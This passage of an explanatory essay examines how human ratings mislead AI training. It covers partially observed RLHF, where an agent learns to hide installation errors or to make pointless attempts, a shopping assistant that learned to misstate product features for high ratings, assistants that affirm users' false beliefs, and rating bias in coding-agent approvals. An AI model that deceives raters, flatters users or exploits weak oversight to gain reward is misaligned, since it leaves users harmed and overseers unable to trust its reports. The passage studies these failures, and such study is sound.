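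More suspicion creates a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent ought to stop after the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals an error values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. A normal installation attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and looks like −2.5 to her. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means sacrificing value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal one doesn't look best, the learned policy must show at least one of these two faults compared with the optimal one. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

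The natural correction is to give the learner an accurate model of what the rater sees and believes. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong action, this correction led to the right action in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth case, which is shown in the table. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the learner can't tell from the rater's choices how much she would value each kind of success. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with the hiding command would fit her choices perfectly.

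Where a rater's choices do determine her values, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But the researchers chose their simulated raters' beliefs, whereas someone would have to find out what real raters believe. Another option is to combine many cheap ratings of logs with a few expensive ratings by people who inspect everything.

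### Rating advice before and after acting on it

A user can read all of an assistant's advice and still not know what will happen if she follows it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings people give right after a conversation with ratings they give once they know the outcome.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants to help customers choose between three products. The assistant could see every feature, but the customer had to ask about them. One group of models was trained on immediate feedback, as in ordinary RLHF. For the other group, a language model first simulated what the customer would buy and whether the product met her needs, and the evaluator gave feedback after seeing the simulated outcome. They call this method *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). The evaluators during training were also language models.

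The simulation removes a reason to lie. If the assistant tells a customer that a television has an 8K screen when it doesn't, she may be pleased and immediately rate the assistant highly. In the simulation, the television lacks an 8K screen whatever the assistant claims. The simulator can be wrong about the world, but the assistant can't gain by influencing its errors as long as they don't depend on what the assistant says.

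Liang and colleagues then tested the models on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and questioned one of the two assistants before deciding whether to buy. They rated the assistant, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

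*True utility* was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,000, paying $1,250 for another one gives a utility of 0.8.

| Average result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
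| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing, but a company that looked only at initial ratings would judge these assistants equally good.

People's first ratings of the assistant trained with hindsight were correlated with true utility (p = 0.0005), but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant (p = 0.47). Immediate ratings can therefore predict true utility when an assistant is honest and stop predicting it once the assistant has been trained to please. A developer who checks that ratings predict good outcomes before training on them would have to check again afterwards.

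Shopping suits this method unusually well because product features, such as whether a television has an 8K screen, are clear-cut and the customer soon discovers them. The researchers also gave participants their requirements and a few fixed questions to choose from, with prepared answers. It is much harder to simulate what happens after someone is advised to leave a partner or change careers, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences may need more adaptive simulations. A person may also judge the outcome using beliefs she got from the assistant.

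### Real users' ratings of potentially harmful conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer app, from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, which a conversation has if it could distort a user's beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that intelligence agencies are following them, or write every message a user sends to a romantic interest.

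Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A language model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its labels were within one severity level of a human's.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This would be expected if people reward assistants for agreeing with them, but the comparison doesn't establish that they do. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software, and people may rate personal conversations more warmly for other reasons, such as gratitude for being able to talk. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some users may want to defer to an assistant,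 and stress that deferring isn't always harmful.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues used invented prompts to test a preference model (a type of reward model) that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It still sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more disempowerment potential.

Users' follow-up messages in these conversations show how a learner can be misled. The researchers looked for signs of actual harm and found that in 0.018% of conversations, users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, typically by sending a message it had written. Many immediately said they regretted it, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me". A learner could treat such complaints as negative feedback.

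In another 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, in some cases by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users still expressed these beliefs afterward, and some thanked the assistant for opening their eyes. A learner that counted thanks as approval would have rewarded the assistant for this harm, the more common of the two. Asking these users for a rating after they had acted wouldn't necessarily help, because most still thought the assistant had been right.

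Both figures are probably too low, because users who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so, and others may never discover that the advice was wrong.

### Who leaves feedback

Ratings also depend on who chooses to give them. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues say they can't tell whether this happened because the assistant changed, users came to trust it more, or different people started leaving ratings.

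Suppose an assistant gives a flattering answer to 1,000 users, of whom 200 like it and 800 would have preferred a frank one. The 200 are delighted, and 10% of them click thumbs-up. The 800 are only mildly irritated, and 1% of them click thumbs-down. The developer receives 20 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, so 71% of the ratings are positive even though 80% of users would have preferred a frank answer.

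More users wouldn't change that proportion, and the developer can't correct it from the low response rate. If 714 users had liked the answer and 286 had disliked it, and 2.8% of each group had clicked, the totals would be the same. Without assumptions about the 972 people who didn't click, the developer knows only that between 2% and 99.2% of users liked the answer.

Asking a random sample of users helps a lot, even if not everyone replies. Suppose the developer asks 100 users and 90 answer, of whom 18 liked the assistant's reply. The other 10 could raise the total to 28 at most, so the developer can conclude that between 18% and 28% of the sample liked it, a far narrower range from a tenth as many people. But random sampling only addresses bias in who responds. It would not have corrected the rating of 3.74 out of 5 that customers gave the shopping assistant before they discovered what they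 had bought.

Users who found an assistant's flattery unbearable may have switched to a competitor, so the remaining ratings come increasingly from people who can tolerate it. Others may rate strategically, like the listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song he hated. Williams and colleagues mention the more extreme possibility that some users reward harmful behaviour to encourage it.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

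Coding agents collect a different kind of reaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it edits files or runs commands on the user's computer. Users can also approve all actions in advance or interrupt the agent while it works.

Anthropic examined how people use these controls in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which The Greek Courier (2026) republished. According to Blockchain News, about 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder describes this as not much more often, which is fair in percentage points, but the rate was nearly double.

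Neither interruptions nor automatic approval reliably shows what users think of an agent. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but someone who has approved everything in advance can stop it only by interrupting. The two groups may therefore have the same opinion of the agent and express it through different controls. A learner that treated every interruption as a complaint would infer that the agent serves experienced users worse, while one that treated automatic approval as praise would infer that it serves them better.

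For this change of controls to explain the entire increase, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% without it, assuming that sessions have equal numbers of turns and each way of working has a constant rate of interruption. That difference is rather extreme, so a mixture of causes seems more likely. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks or be better at noticing when it is going wrong.

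Experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged more than four a day, and people who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before. The differences between new and experienced users may therefore partly reflect who stayed. Anthropic chose Claude Code because the company could follow its users across sessions, but acknowledges that one product can't represent coding agents in general.

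Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, and adds that some of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product. A third explanation is fatigue. Anthropic writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that constant requests for permission lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

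Fatigue can make an unchanged agent seem to improve. Suppose a user approves 80% of the requests that she reads, and approves the rest without reading them. A learner applies the acceptance rule with a standard of 0 to all her approvals:

| Share of requests she reads | Share she approves | Inferred value of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 98% | 3.9 |

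The agent's actions are just as good in the last row as in the first. If the developer trained the agent on these approvals, the training would also do less and less to discourage the actions she would have refused.

Asking for permission less often might make people read the remaining requests more carefully. Anthropic built its auto mode as a safer way to skip permission requests than switching them off entirely. But when an agent acts without asking, the developer gets no judgement of that action unless the user is watching. The remaining approvals would cover only actions that the software flagged for approval, so they would provide little evidence about dangerous actions it misclassified as routine.
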